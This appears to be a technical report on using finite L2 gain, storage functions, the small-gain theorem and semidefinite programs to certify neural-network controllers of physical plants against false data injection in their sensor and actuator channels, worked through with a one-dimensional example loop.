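# Finite L2 gain as a guarantee for learned controllers under adversarial injections

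## Feedback loops, injected signals and signal energy

A system has finite L2 gain when the size of its output, measured over all of time, never exceeds a fixed multiple of the size of its input. Engineers have used this property since the 1960s to limit the effect of wind, friction or sensor noise on a machine. It applies equally to inputs chosen to do harm. This makes it useful for learned controllers, which are functions, usually neural networks, whose parameters come from training, for instance by reinforcement learning. Nobody can determine how such a controller will behave just by inspecting its parameters.

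### The loop and where a signal can enter it

The plant is the physical process being controlled, such as a vehicle, a generator or a set of water tanks. Its state, written x, is a list of numbers that captures everything about the past that matters for the future. Sensors report a measurement of all or part of the state. The controller computes a command u from the measurement, an actuator applies the command, the state changes, and the sensors measure again. A learned controller is also called a policy, written π.

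Measurements and commands often travel over radio links or the internet, and an attacker who gets into those channels can change them. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) models this as one signal added to the command the actuator receives and another added to the measurement the controller receives. Ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix mark which channels the attacker controls. The security literature calls such an attack false data injection. In this report, an injection is any such added signal, written d when it is added to the command and v when it is added to the measurement. A standard example of a real attack on a control system, cited in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012), is the January 2000 attack on a sewage control system in Queensland, Australia.

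The same term appears in machine learning without an adversary. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, write the command as the policy's output plus a signal e, the random exploration that a reinforcement learner adds to its actions during training. Mathematically, e and d are the same, so a limit on the effect of one also applies to the other.

A loop small enough to check by hand will serve throughout:

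x' = x + u + d,  u = −π(x + v)

Here x is a single number, x' is its rate of change, and π(y) lies between 2y and 4y for every measurement y. Without a controller the plant is x' = x, and any deviation from zero doubles every 0.69 time units. The policy applies a correction of two to four times the deviation, which is enough to reverse the growth. The network π(y) = 2y + 2 tanh(y), a single neuron beside a direct linear connection, meets this condition because its slope is 4 near zero and falls towards 2 further out. The condition also requires π(0) = 0, which a newly trained network will usually miss slightly unless someone subtracts the offset. It does not limit how sharply π can change between two nearby measurements, which requires the incremental gain.

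### Signal energy

The energy of a signal s is the integral over time of its squared size, ∫|s(t)|² dt. For a controller that works in discrete steps, the integral becomes a sum over the steps. The square root of the energy is the L2 norm, written ‖s‖. The term "energy" comes from circuits, where the power delivered to a resistor is proportional to the square of the voltage across it. For an injection, energy is only a measure of size, because an attacker who writes false numbers into a data packet can write large ones as easily as small ones.

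A brief jolt and a faint, long-lasting bias injected at the command can have the same energy. An injection of height 10 that lasts 0.01 time units has energy 10² × 0.01 = 1, and an injection of height 0.1 that lasts 100 time units also has energy 0.1² × 100 = 1.

Some ordinary signals, such as a nonzero constant or a sine wave that never stops, have infinite energy. Before a loop is proved stable, its output might also grow forever, so a theory that admitted only finite-energy signals would assume what it was meant to prove. Willems (1971) argues in *The Generation of Lyapunov Functions for Input-Output Stable Systems* that, because questions about stability concern the remote future, it would be inappropriate to restrict the future in advance. The extended space, L2e, therefore contains every signal whose energy is finite up to each finite time T, even if that energy grows without bound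 as T increases. It includes e^t, whose energy up to T is (e^(2T) − 1)/2, but not 1/(1 − t), whose energy becomes infinite by t = 1. *Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) describes L2 as roughly the well-behaved signals and L2e as most of those one may have to deal with.

Attacks also make the larger space necessary in practice. Suppose π(y) = 2y, so the example loop becomes x' = −x + d, and an attacker who can read the state sets d = 2x. The loop is then x' = x, and from any nonzero initial state both the state and the injection grow without limit. Neither has finite total energy, but up to any finite time T both energies are finite, so we can still compare them. The output's energy is a quarter of the injection's.

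For any of this to make sense, the loop must also be well-posed, meaning that each injection in L2e, from each initial state, produces exactly one response in L2e. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of a loop that fails this condition. Two components each pass their input straight through and feed the other, and a signal enters at each junction. The equations then have no solution unless the two added signals cancel. In this report's example loop, the plant responds to its input gradually, so this failure cannot occur, and the loop has exactly one solution when the network is built from the usual activation functions.

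### L2 gain

Write z for the output of interest, which in the example loop is x itself. The L2 gain from d to z is the smallest number γ for which

∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt + β(x(0))

holds for every injection d in L2e, every initial state and every time T. The last term is an allowance for the initial state: β is never negative, and it is zero when the loop starts at rest. The loop needs the allowance because a plant that starts away from zero produces output with no help from an attacker. With π(y) = 2y, x(0) = 1 and no injection, x decays as e^(−t) and has energy 1/2, so the ratio of output to injection would be infinite. From rest, the allowance vanishes and γ bounds ‖z‖/‖d‖. Testing the inequality at every finite T loses nothing. For a causal system, one whose output never depends on future inputs, *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017)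 recalls that the finite-time test and the test over all time are equivalent.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses the same inequality in discrete time. It requires a non-negative function V of the state that is zero at the origin and whose increase over any number of steps is at most the sum of γ²|d|² − |z|² over those steps. Because V is never negative, its final value can be dropped, which leaves the inequality above with V(x(0)) as the allowance.

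γ is a ratio of norms. The ratio of energies is γ². The example loop makes the difference visible if the attacker moves to the sensor. With π(y) = 2y and an injection v at the measurement, the loop is x' = −x − 2v, so v acts exactly as a command injection twice its size would. The gain from d is 1 and the gain from v is 2, which means that output energy can approach four times the energy of v. The literature is careless about this. Jin and Lavaei define the gain as a ratio of "total energy" and then write norms in the formula, while an example a few pages later correctly puts γ² between the two energies. Their formula also divides by the norm of the whole command, policy output included. For an attack, the denominator has to be the injected part alone, since the policy's own effort is no measure of what the attacker put in.

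Because γ bounds the effect of every injection, most injections do much less than it allows. When π(y) = 2y and the loop starts at rest, a pulse of height A and length T at the command produces output energy A²(T − 1 + e^(−T)). This is 0.005 for the short pulse above and 0.99 for the long, weak one. The two injections have equal energy, but their output energies differ by a factor of about 200, though x stays below 0.1 in both cases. The output energy gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the weak signal is made longer and its height is reduced to keep its energy at 1.

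*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* notes that robust control, which designs for worst cases, generally treats disturbances as natural and bounded. A gain bound makes no assumption about whether a disturbance is natural or what an attacker knows. The inequality therefore also covers injections designed by the attacker Anand and colleagues assume, who knows the plant, the controller and the alarm threshold. Whether the injection must be bounded depends on the certificate. The definition above places no cap on d, but Junnarkar and colleagues certify performance on bounded sets, so their guarantee does not cover an attacker who exceeds their limit on the injection at any one step.

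### Stability with an input and without one

A system is input-output stable in the L2 sense when finite-energy inputs produce finite-energy outputs. Finite gain, the stronger and more useful version, requires one constant that bounds the amplification of every input. Teel and colleagues also allow the gain to be a curve instead of a constant, so a system can amplify large inputs proportionally more than small ones and still count as stable.

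The older notion of stability, due to Lyapunov, concerns whether a system with no input returns to its resting point after being pushed away from it. Much of the safety work on learned controllers proves this kind of stability, which is enough to guarantee finite gand only when the system is linear. Lecture slides from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) state that internal stability of a linear system implies finite gains, then show a nonlinear system that is exponentially stable without input but unstable under an input that decays to zero.

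*External Input-Output Stability* (Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese) gives the example x' = −x + e^(xu). With u = 0, this becomes x' = −x + 1, and x settles at 1 from any starting point. With u = 1, it becomes x' = −x + e^x, which is positive for every x, so x grows for as long as the input lasts. Starting from 1, x reaches infinity in a little over half a time unit. An injection of height 1 and energy below 1 can therefore drive the state to infinity, even though the system passes any test of stability without a disturbance.

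The implication can also fail in the other direction. In another of their examples, the state has two parts, with x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₁ + u, and the output is the difference x₁ − x₂. The difference obeys a stable equation of its own, so the gain from u to the output is finite. But the sum x₁ + x₂ grows exponentially and does not appear in the output. A finite gain therefore protects only what the designer put into the output. Willems proved that, roughly, if inputs can reach every state and every state shows up in the output, then input-output stability implies stability without disturbances. The example loop outputs its whole state, so no part of the state is hidden.

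### Where the idea came from, and why energy

Teel and colleagues trace input-output analysis to the feedback amplifier that H. S. Black developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1927, and to the design tools for linear loops that Nyquist and Bode built there over the next two decades. George Zames at MIT and Irwin Sandberg at Bell did most of the work of extending the analysis to nonlinear systems. Sandberg published two papers in the Bell System's journal in 1964, and *Input-Output Stability A General Viewpoint*, by Falb, Freedman and Zames, lists them among the results it extends. Zames had already defined the gain of a system in his doctoral thesis, according to the memorial article *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998). The first theorem in his *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966) is that the closed loop is bounded if the open-loop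 gain is below one.

Zames was interested in systems that nobody could model exactly, such as amplifiers with many imperfect stages. He thought coarse information about a component might be enough to judge a loop, perhaps "even without knowing details of internal structure". An engineer with a trained network is in a similar position, because its thousands of weights are all available but explain very little. A coarse fact like "π(y) lies between 2y and 4y" can be proved and is enough to judge the loop.

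A signal's size can be measured in other ways, such as by its peak value, but energy has the advantage that it adds. The energy up to noon plus the energy after noon is the total, which is not true of peaks, so one can keep a running account of the energy that has gone in and come out. Energy is also quadratic, so for linear equations, checking whether one energy exceeds another reduces to checking the sign of a matrix, which computers do well. However, a limit on energy does not limit a signal's height. Dahleh and colleagues describe a train of spikes, the k-th of height k and width 1/k⁴, whose total energy is finite although their heights grow without bound.

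For linear systems there is a further reason. When a sine wave of frequency ω enters a stable linear loop, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by a factor that depends on ω. By Parseval's theorem, a signal's total energy is the same whether it is summed over time or over frequencies. Each frequency's share of the input energy is multiplied by the square of its factor, so the output energy is at most the input energy times the square of the largest factor, and an input concentrated near the worst frequency comes arbitrarily close to this bound. The L2 gain is therefore the peak of the frequency response. In the example loop with π(y) = 2y, the factor from d to x is 1/√(1 + ω²), which peaks at 1 when ω = 0. This is why the long, weak injection had a much larger effect than the jolt. With π(y) = 4y, the factor is 1/√(9 + ω²), and the gain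 falls to 1/3. If the policy is a curve between those two lines, the loop has no such frequency response, so its gain has to be found by tracking the energy directly.

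## What a finite gain guarantees and how it is proved

Tracking the energy in a loop requires some measure of how much energy the loop currently holds. A storage function V provides one by assigning a non-negative number to each state. The loop satisfies the dissipation inequality for a given γ if, for every injection, every initial state and every time T,

V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) + ∫₀ᵀ (γ²|d|² − |z|²) dt

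The loop's stored energy can rise by at most γ² times the injected energy, minus the output energy. The loop can therefore lose energy internally but cannot create any. *Dissipative dynamical systems part I* (Willems, 1972) set out the general theory. According to *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis* (2021), this theory extended Lyapunov's methods from isolated systems to systems with inputs and outputs.

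The gain bound follows in one step. V(x(T)) is never negative, so we can drop it and rearrange:

∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt + V(x(0))

This is the definition of gain from the previous section, with V(x(0)) as the allowance for the initial state.

If V is smooth, the dissipation inequality can be proved by showing that V's rate of change satisfies V' ≤ γ²|d|² − |z|² for every state and every value of d. Integrating both sides from 0 to T then gives the dissipation inequality for every signal, without checking signals one by one. For controllers that work in steps, *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) replaces V' with the change V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) and sums over the steps instead of integrating. Conventions differ. van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, halves both terms on the right, so his allowance is 2V(x(0)), while Korda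 (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, writes γ for what this report calls γ².

### The gains of the example loop

At any instant the policy multiplies its measurement by some number k between 2 and 4, and k can change as the measurement changes. Take V = x² and let the attacker inject only at the command. Then

V' = 2x(x − kx + d) ≤ −2x² + 2xd = d² − x² − (d − x)² ≤ d² − x²

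The first inequality uses k ≥ 2. The result is the dissipation inequality with γ = 1, so the energy of x never exceeds the energy of d plus x(0)².

With an injection v at the sensor and none at the command, V' = 2x(x − k(x + v)). Subtracting this from 4v² − x² and completing the square gives

4v² − x² − V' = (2v + kx/2)² + (k − 2)(6 − k)x²/4

The right-hand side cannot be negative while k stays between 2 and 6, and the policy keeps k between 2 and 4. Therefore V' ≤ 4v² − x², which is the dissipation inequality with γ = 2. If an attacker controls both channels, a similar calculation gives a slightly larger gain of √5, about 2.24, from the pair (d, v) to x.

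Both single-channel bounds are tight when π(y) = 2y. In that case x' = d − x, the first calculation has no slack apart from the squared term, and integrating it gives an exact account:

∫₀ᵀ x² dt = ∫₀ᵀ d² dt + x(0)² − x(T)² − ∫₀ᵀ (x')² dt

When the loop starts from rest, the attacker loses only the energy still held in the loop at time T and the energy used to move the state. Moving the state slowly takes almost no energy, which is why the long, weak pulse of the previous section came within 1% of the bound. No finite-energy injection reaches the bound exactly, since x would have to be nonzero without having moved from zero. A sensor injection v enters this loop as −2v, so by the same argument the sensor gain is exactly 2.

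The one-neuron network π(y) = 2y + 2 tanh(y) also has a command gain of 1. Its slope near zero is 4, so a small constant d moves x by only about d/3. A large constant d eventually moves x to about d − 2, because the tanh term cannot contribute more than 2. For d = 100, the ratio of x to d is about 0.98. Tests with only small injections would therefore underestimate the gain by a factor of about three. In general, any simulated attack gives a lower bound on γ, and a storage function gives an upper bound.

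### Whether a storage function always exists

A theorem in van der Schaft shows that a storage function, like V = x² above, exists whenever the gain bound is true, at least if injections can bring the loop from rest to every state. Suppose the loop starts in state x and the attacker tries to maximize the output energy minus γ² times the injected energy. The most the attacker can obtain, over all injections and all durations, is the available storage at x. If the available storage is finite at every state, it is itself a storage function, and apart from an added constant it is the smallest one. If it is infinite at some state, no storage function exists.

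In the example loop with π(y) = 2y and γ = 1, the available storage follows from the exact account. The net amount obtained from x(0) is x(0)² − x(T)² − ∫(x')² dt. If the attacker moves the state to zero at constant speed over a time T, the integral equals x(0)²/T, so the net amount approaches x(0)² as T grows. The supremum is therefore x(0)², and V = x² is the available storage.

A larger gain bound γ allows more storage functions. For V = px², the dissipation inequality holds when p² − 2γ²p + γ² ≤ 0. With γ² = 4/3, any p from 2/3 to 2 satisfies this. As γ falls towards 1, the interval shrinks to the single value p = 1, and below 1 no p works. For γ² = 4/3, the largest of these functions, 2x², is the required supply, which is the least net energy that can bring the loop from rest to x. Any weighted average of two storage functions is also a storage function, so the set of them is convex,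 which makes it easier for a computer to search.

However, a storage function can exist without anyone being able to find it. Korda proved that, even without injections, no algorithm can decide for every linear plant controlled by a ReLU network whether the loop is stable. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) Practical methods search only a restricted family of functions V, so a failed search does not prove that the loop is unsafe.

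### The small-gain theorem

Another way to bound a loop's gain is to split the loop into two components and bound each one separately. Suppose H₁ has gain γ₁ and H₂ has gain γ₂. Each feeds the other, and outside signals r₁ and r₂ enter at the two junctions:

e₁ = r₁ + H₂(e₂),  e₂ = r₂ + H₁(e₁)

The small-gain theorem, which Zames published in 1966, says that if γ₁γ₂ < 1, the gain from the outside signals to e₁ and e₂ is finite. To prove it, write ‖·‖_T for the L2 norm up to time T and start both components at rest. Applying the triangle inequality and then the two gains gives

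‖e₁‖_T ≤ ‖r₁‖_T + γ₂‖e₂‖_T ≤ ‖r₁‖_T + γ₂‖r₂‖_T + γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖_T

Move the last term to the left and divide by 1 − γ₁γ₂:

‖e₁‖_T ≤ (‖r₁‖_T + γ₂‖r₂‖_T) / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

The same argument bounds e₂, and the bound does not depend on T. The subtraction is valid only because ‖e₁‖_T is finite, which is why the theory uses the extended space L2e. With norms over all time, both sides could be infinite and the subtraction would be meaningless. Intuitively, a signal shrinks by at least the factor γ₁γ₂ on each trip around the loop, so the contributions from successive trips add up like a geometric series.

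The theorem does not apply to the example loop as it stands, because the plant x' = x + u + d is unstable and has no finite gain. The remedy is to move part of the policy into the plant. The middle of the range from 2y to 4y is 3y, so write π(y) = 3y + w(y), where the remainder w(y) is never larger than |y|. With an injection at the command, the loop becomes

x' = −2x + (d − w(x))

One component is now the stable system x' = −2x + input, whose gain is 1/2, and the other is the remainder, whose gain is at most 1. The product of the gains is at most 1/2, so the theorem applies. The two gains give ‖x‖ ≤ ½(‖d‖ + ‖w‖) ≤ ½‖d‖ + ½‖x‖, and hence ‖x‖ ≤ ‖d‖. This again gives γ = 1, without using a storage function for the whole loop.

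For an injection at the sensor, the same method gives a worse bound than before. The equation is x' = −2x − 3v − w(x + v), and the triangle inequality gives ‖x‖ ≤ ½(3‖v‖ + ‖x‖ + ‖v‖), so ‖x‖ ≤ 4‖v‖, while the true bound is 2‖v‖. The calculation in effect allows the policy to respond to v with slope 4 and to x with slope 2 at the same time. No policy can do that, because its only input is the sum x + v. The storage function avoided this problem because it used one value of k for both.

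The theorem also doesn't account for signs. An injection d = −1000x has a gain of 1000 from x to d, far more than the small-gain condition allows, but it helps stabilise the loop. Passivity is a related property that accounts for signs by measuring the supplied energy as the product xd. With V = x²/2, the example loop satisfies V' ≤ xd − x². An injection that always opposes the state makes xd negative, so it can only speed up the decay of V. The same inequality also bounds the gain by 1, because a system with V' ≤ xd − εx² has gain at most 1/ε, as Khong and van der Schaft recall in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*.

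Both theorems have versions in which a weighted sum of the components' storage functions is a storage function for the loop. *A Generalized Stability Theorem for Interconnections of Dissipative Behaviors* (Repášová and van Waarde, 2026) derives the small-gain and passivity theorems as special cases of a single theorem for linear systems. That theorem adds to the sum a term that couples the two components, so it can certify some loops that no sum of separate storage functions can.

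### What the bound covers

In the example loop, V' ≤ d² − x² holds for every x and d, however the attacker chose d. An attacker who knows the policy's exact parameters and the current state can therefore use them to get closer to the bound, but cannot exceed it. This is unusual in security, where many defences depend on a secret.

The bound also holds at every finite time, which makes it useful against attacks that never stop. Divide it by T:

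(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ γ² (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt + V(x(0))/T

The last term goes to zero as T grows, so in the long run the output's average power is at most γ² times the injection's average power. A constant bias of 0.1 added to the command in the example loop has infinite total energy, but the long-run root-mean-square value of x is still at most 0.1. With π(y) = 2y, x settles at exactly 0.1. The average can stay small even if x is briefly large, so bounding peak values takes a separate argument.

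Injections that react to the state need more care. The gain bound held against the rule d = 2x in the previous section, but it was no help, because the loop itself was supplying the injection's energy and both signals grew without limit. What helps here is the small-gain theorem, with the certified loop as one component and the attacker as the other. Suppose the attacker sends d = A(x) + d₀, where A is any causal rule with gain at most α and d₀ is whatever else the attacker adds. If γα < 1, then starting from rest

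‖x‖_T ≤ γ‖d₀‖_T / (1 − γα)

A certified gain of γ thus guarantees stability against every reacting injection with gain below 1/γ. The rule A may be nonlinear, change over time or have memory. In the example loop, A could be d(t) = 0.9x(t − 5), which injects nine tenths of the state from five time units ago. A delay does not increase a signal's energy, so the gain of this rule is at most 0.9.

The case d = cx shows that this margin is exact. With π(y) = 2y, the loop becomes x' = (c − 1)x, which is stable exactly when c < 1, matching the margin 1/γ = 1. At the sensor, γ = 2, so the margin is 1/2. If an attacker sets v = −x/2, the policy receives half the true deviation and applies half the correction. Then x' = 0, and the state no longer returns to zero.

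The small-gain condition also has no slack in at least a broad class of other loops. Khong and van der Schaft proved that a system's gain must be below 1/α if the closed loop stays stable, with one fixed bound on its gain, under every feedback of gain up to α. Their proof covers linear time-invariant systems, with or without certain time-varying linear maps before and after them. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* reports a necessary and sufficient condition for nonlinear plants, using a modified "asymptotic gain". For such systems, an attacker whose reacting gain exceeds the margin can find some rule that destroys the guarantee, although many rules with that gain will be harmless.

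The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the sensor gain. Suppose a policy for the plant x' = x + u sends no command when every measurement so far has been zero. If its gain from v to x were below 1, the loop would have to remain stable under the injection v = −x, whose gain is 1. But this injection makes every measurement zero, so the policy sends no command and x grows as e^t. The gain from sensor to state must therefore be at least 1 for every such policy, regardless of network size or training time. A linear policy of slope k has a sensor gain of k/(k − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows, and a command gain of 1/(k − 1), which approaches 0.

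Errors in the plant model use up the same margin as reacting injections. Suppose the true plant is x' = 1.5x + u + d, which grows faster than the designer assumed. The extra 0.5x enters exactly where a command injection would, and it has gain 1/2. The loop stays stable because 1/2 is less than 1/γ, but the gain bound for the remaining injection rises from 1 to 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2. When π(y) = 2y, the loop is x' = −0.5x + d, and its true gain equals this bound. A reacting attacker now needs only c = 0.5 to stop the state from returning to zero. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) likewise uses one signal w for both outside disturbances and modelling errors, and lets w depend arbitrarily on the state and the command within a bound that holds at each instant.

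### The worst case as a game

So far the policy has been fixed and only the attacker has had a choice. A designer also chooses the policy, which turns the problem into a game over the quantity

J = ∫₀^∞ (|z|² − γ²|d|²) dt

The attacker picks d to make J large, and the designer picks the policy to make it small. If a policy keeps J at or below zero for every d when the system starts at rest, the gain is at most γ. Finding such policies is the subject of H-infinity control, a branch of control theory named after the H-infinity norm. For a stable linear system, this norm is the L2 gain and equals the peak of the frequency response. Donti and colleagues cite earlier work that used reinforcement learning to play this game, with the controller as minimiser and the disturbance as maximiser.

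The example plant is simple enough to solve by hand. If only x counted as output, the designer would choose an infinitely steep policy, so let the output also include the command, with |z|² = x² + u². Try V = px² for the value of the game. At each instant the two players compete over

2px(x + u + d) + x² + u² − γ²d²

The designer's best choice is u = −px and the attacker's is d = px/γ². Neither gains by seeing the other's move first, because u and d appear in separate terms. Substituting both choices and setting the result to zero gives p²(1 − 1/γ²) − 2p − 1 = 0.

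If γ is infinite, injections are penalized so heavily that the attacker does nothing, and the best slope is p = 1 + √2, about 2.41, which is the ordinary optimal policy for a plant without disturbances. Requiring γ = 1.51 raises the slope to 4, and as γ approaches 1 the slope grows without bound. No policy can meet the requirement at γ = 1 or below. A policy prepared for a stronger attacker reacts more sharply and uses more effort even when nobody is attacking.

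The attacker's best strategy is also a feedback rule, d = px/γ², rather than a fixed waveform. At γ = 1.51 it is d = 1.75x, which pushes the state further in the direction it has already moved. An attacker who wants something other than a large J, such as damage to one particular component, may choose a different d. The bound still applies, since it covers every d, but it may be a poor estimate of the harm.

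### Frequencies and Bode's integral

An attacker who cannot see the state of a linear loop can still approach the worst case by injecting a sine wave. Let G(ω) be the magnitude of the loop's frequency response and ω₀ the frequency at which it peaks. The attacker injects sin(ω₀t) for a time T and then stops, so the injected energy is about T/2. After a brief transient, the output is a sine wave of amplitude G(ω₀), and its energy is about G(ω₀)²T/2. The transients at the start and end change this energy by an amount that does not grow with T. As T increases, the ratio of output energy to injected energy therefore approaches G(ω₀)², which is γ². In the example loop ω₀ is zero, so the attacker injects a constant instead of a sine wave.

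A designer might hope to lower the response at ω₀ and leave it alone elsewhere. Bode's integral usually rules this out. The integral concerns the sensitivity S, which for a command injection is the ratio between what reaches the plant, u + d, and what the attacker injected, d. Where |S| is below 1, the policy cancels part of the injection. Where it is above 1, the policy's reaction makes things worse. Let L be the combined response of policy and plant, so that S = 1/(1 + L). If L falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies and the closed loop is stable, then

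∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the plant's and policy's unstable poles)

A pole is a growth or decay rate of the system without feedback, and the plant x' = x has an unstable pole at 1. The right-hand side does not depend on how the designer tunes a stable policy. Lowering ln|S| over one range of frequencies must therefore raise it over another, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

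That constraint does not apply to the example loop, because its L falls off only as 1/ω. Chen's *Principles of Feedback Design* gives the formula for such loops, which subtracts π/2 times the limit of sL(s) as s grows. For a linear policy of slope k, this makes the integral π − πk/2. At k = 2 the integral is zero, and |S| = 1 at every frequency. At k = 4 it is −π, and |S| is below 1 everywhere, so a steeper policy improves the response to command injections at every frequency.

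This freedom exists only in an idealised loop. Suppose the actuator takes about 0.1 time units to respond, which multiplies L by 1/(0.1s + 1). The integral is now π for every slope that keeps the loop stable. Raising the slope from 4 to 10 reduces the zero-frequency response of x to d from 0.33 to 0.11, but it increases the response at every frequency above 7.7, for example from 0.088 to 0.110 at frequency 10. The gain still falls from 0.33 to 0.13, but the worst injection changes from a constant to a sine wave of frequency about 7, which a defender who watches only for slow biases would miss.

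Digital control has the same effect as a slow actuator. Chen notes that in discrete time the trade-off holds even without the faster fall-off at high frequencies. If the example loop measures and acts every 0.1 time units with slope 2, |S| is still 1 for a constant injection but rises to 1.11 at the highest frequency the sampling can represent. Learned policies almost always run on digital hardware, so, unlike the continuous example, they are rarely exempt from the trade-off.

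How much this matters depends on how unstable the plant is. Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, used the integral to explain a long dispute among the designers of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. He compared ln|S| to dirt, which a designer can shovel from one frequency to another but never get rid of. The shovelling has to happen within the range of frequencies where the hardware responds as intended. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, sets out Stein's estimate of the peak that must result:

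peak of |S| ≈ exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

Here p is the unstable pole, Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the aircraft must perform well, and Ωₐ is the highest usable frequency. With Stein's values of 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, the peak is 1.73. A peak of 1.31 or less would have guaranteed one of the usual military stability margins, so the aircraft could barely meet the disputed target, if at all.

Grauer of NASA confirmed the general argument but questioned the value of 40, because the aircraft's structural vibrations began nearer 70 radians per second. Detailed linear models show the same pattern. With the X-29's normal digital control system, the peak rose from 1.3 to 1.8 to 2.7 as the unstable pole moved from 1.5 to 2.9 to 5.1 radians per second.

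Bode's integral applies to linear loops, so for a neural network it describes small signals around an operating point, where a smooth policy is nearly linear. A large injection can move the policy to a part of its curve with a different slope, as with the one-neuron network, and there the frequency response no longer predicts the gain. The dissipation inequality also works for nonlinear policies, but it requires a proved property of the policy, such as π(y) lying between 2y and 4y. For a network with thousands of neurons, proving such a property requires computation.

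## Certifying a trained neural-network controller

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights, then applies a nonlinear activation function such as tanh or ReLU. The linear part fits exactly into the plant's equations. To certify a trained controller, engineers therefore separate out the activations, describe each one by an inequality, and have a computer search for a storage function that works for anything the inequalities allow.

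### From neurons to a semidefinite program

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write the controller in a form that makes this separation explicit. They collect the outputs of all the neurons in one vector η:

η = φ(Wη + Uy + b),  u = Ky + Rη + c

φ applies the activation function to each entry, and the other letters stand for the weights and biases. In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer uses only the outputs of earlier layers, so one can solve the first equation one layer at a time. If neurons feed back on one another within a single step, the equation may have no solution or several. For the usual activations, the equation has exactly one solution if the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1.

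The one-neuron network π(y) = 2y + 2 tanh(y) is small enough to take through the whole method by hand. With an injection at the command, the example loop becomes

x' = −x − 2w + d,  w = tanh(x)

Everything except the second equation is linear. Whatever the sign of x, tanh(x) lies between 0 and x, and a single inequality expresses this:

w(x − w) ≥ 0

A quadratic constraint is a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies. For example, a function whose graph lies between lines through the origin of slope m and M satisfies (w − mz)(Mz − w) ≥ 0, where z is its input and w is its output. For both tanh and ReLU, m is 0 and M is 1.

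The next step is to discard the formula for tanh and keep only the constraint. We look for a storage function V = px², a gain bound γ and a weight λ ≥ 0 such that

V' + x² − γ²d² + 2λw(x − w) ≤ 0

for all numbers x, w and d, including values of w that the network would never produce. For the real network the last term is never negative, so V' ≤ γ²d² − x² follows, which is the dissipation inequality. Substituting the equation for x' turns the condition into

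(1 − 2p)x² + (2λ − 4p)xw − 2λw² + 2pxd − γ²d² ≤ 0

With p = 1, λ = 2 and γ = 1, the left-hand side is −(x − d)² − 4w², which is never positive. The method therefore gives a gain bound of 1, which in this case equals the network's true command gain.

With more neurons, a computer has to find p, λ and γ². A quadratic expression is never positive if and only if its symmetric matrix of coefficients has no positive eigenvalue. The three unknowns enter that matrix linearly, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality, and minimising γ² subject to it is a semidefinite program. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. For a plant with many states, V becomes xᵀPx with an unknown matrix P, and each neuron gets its own weight λ.

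Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, prove the general version for discrete time by summing over time, as in the previous section's derivation of the gain bound. Because they require a strict inequality, the proof also shows that the state returns to zero when there is no injection.

All of this assumes the controller is already fixed. Calafiore and El Ghaoui note that optimising its weights together with V makes the problem nonconvex.

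### Why the bound is safe and how loose it can be

The search covers every function that satisfies the constraints, including the trained network, so whatever the search proves also holds for the network. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) uses this argument to certify a controller for a reaction-diffusion process. Covering every such function also makes the method loose, because the bound has to hold for the worst of them, which may behave much worse than the network.

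Consider a policy with two ReLU neurons:

π(y) = 3 ReLU(y) − 3 ReLU(−y)

This computes 3y, so the example loop is x' = −2x + d and its gain is 1/2. The quadratic constraints, however, require only that each neuron's output lie between 0 and its input. Two neurons that always output 0 also satisfy them. With those neurons the policy outputs 0, the plant is x' = x + d, and the state grows without limit. No storage function can prove a finite gain in that case, so the semidefinite program has no solution, even though the actual loop has finite gain.

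The remedy is to use more of what is known about ReLU. Its output w is never negative, never smaller than its input z, and always equal to one of the two, so w(w − z) = 0. Products of non-negative quantities are non-negative as well, which gives constraints that link different neurons. If w₁ and w₂ are the outputs of the two neurons above, whose inputs are y and −y, then

w₁w₂ ≥ 0,  (w₁ − y)(w₂ + y) ≥ 0

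Together with the two equalities, these give

(w₁ − w₂ − y)² = −w₁w₂ − (w₁ − y)(w₂ + y) ≤ 0

A square cannot be negative, so w₁ − w₂ = y, and the constraints now determine the policy exactly. With these constraints, the semidefinite program can certify any gain bound above 1/2.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues use such products for every pair of neurons and extend them to pairs of time steps. For example, one neuron's current output and another's output two steps ago are also both non-negative. Because these constraints involve past signals and enter the proof as a sum over time, they are integral quadratic constraints. The researchers prove that including signals from further back never makes the best bound worse.

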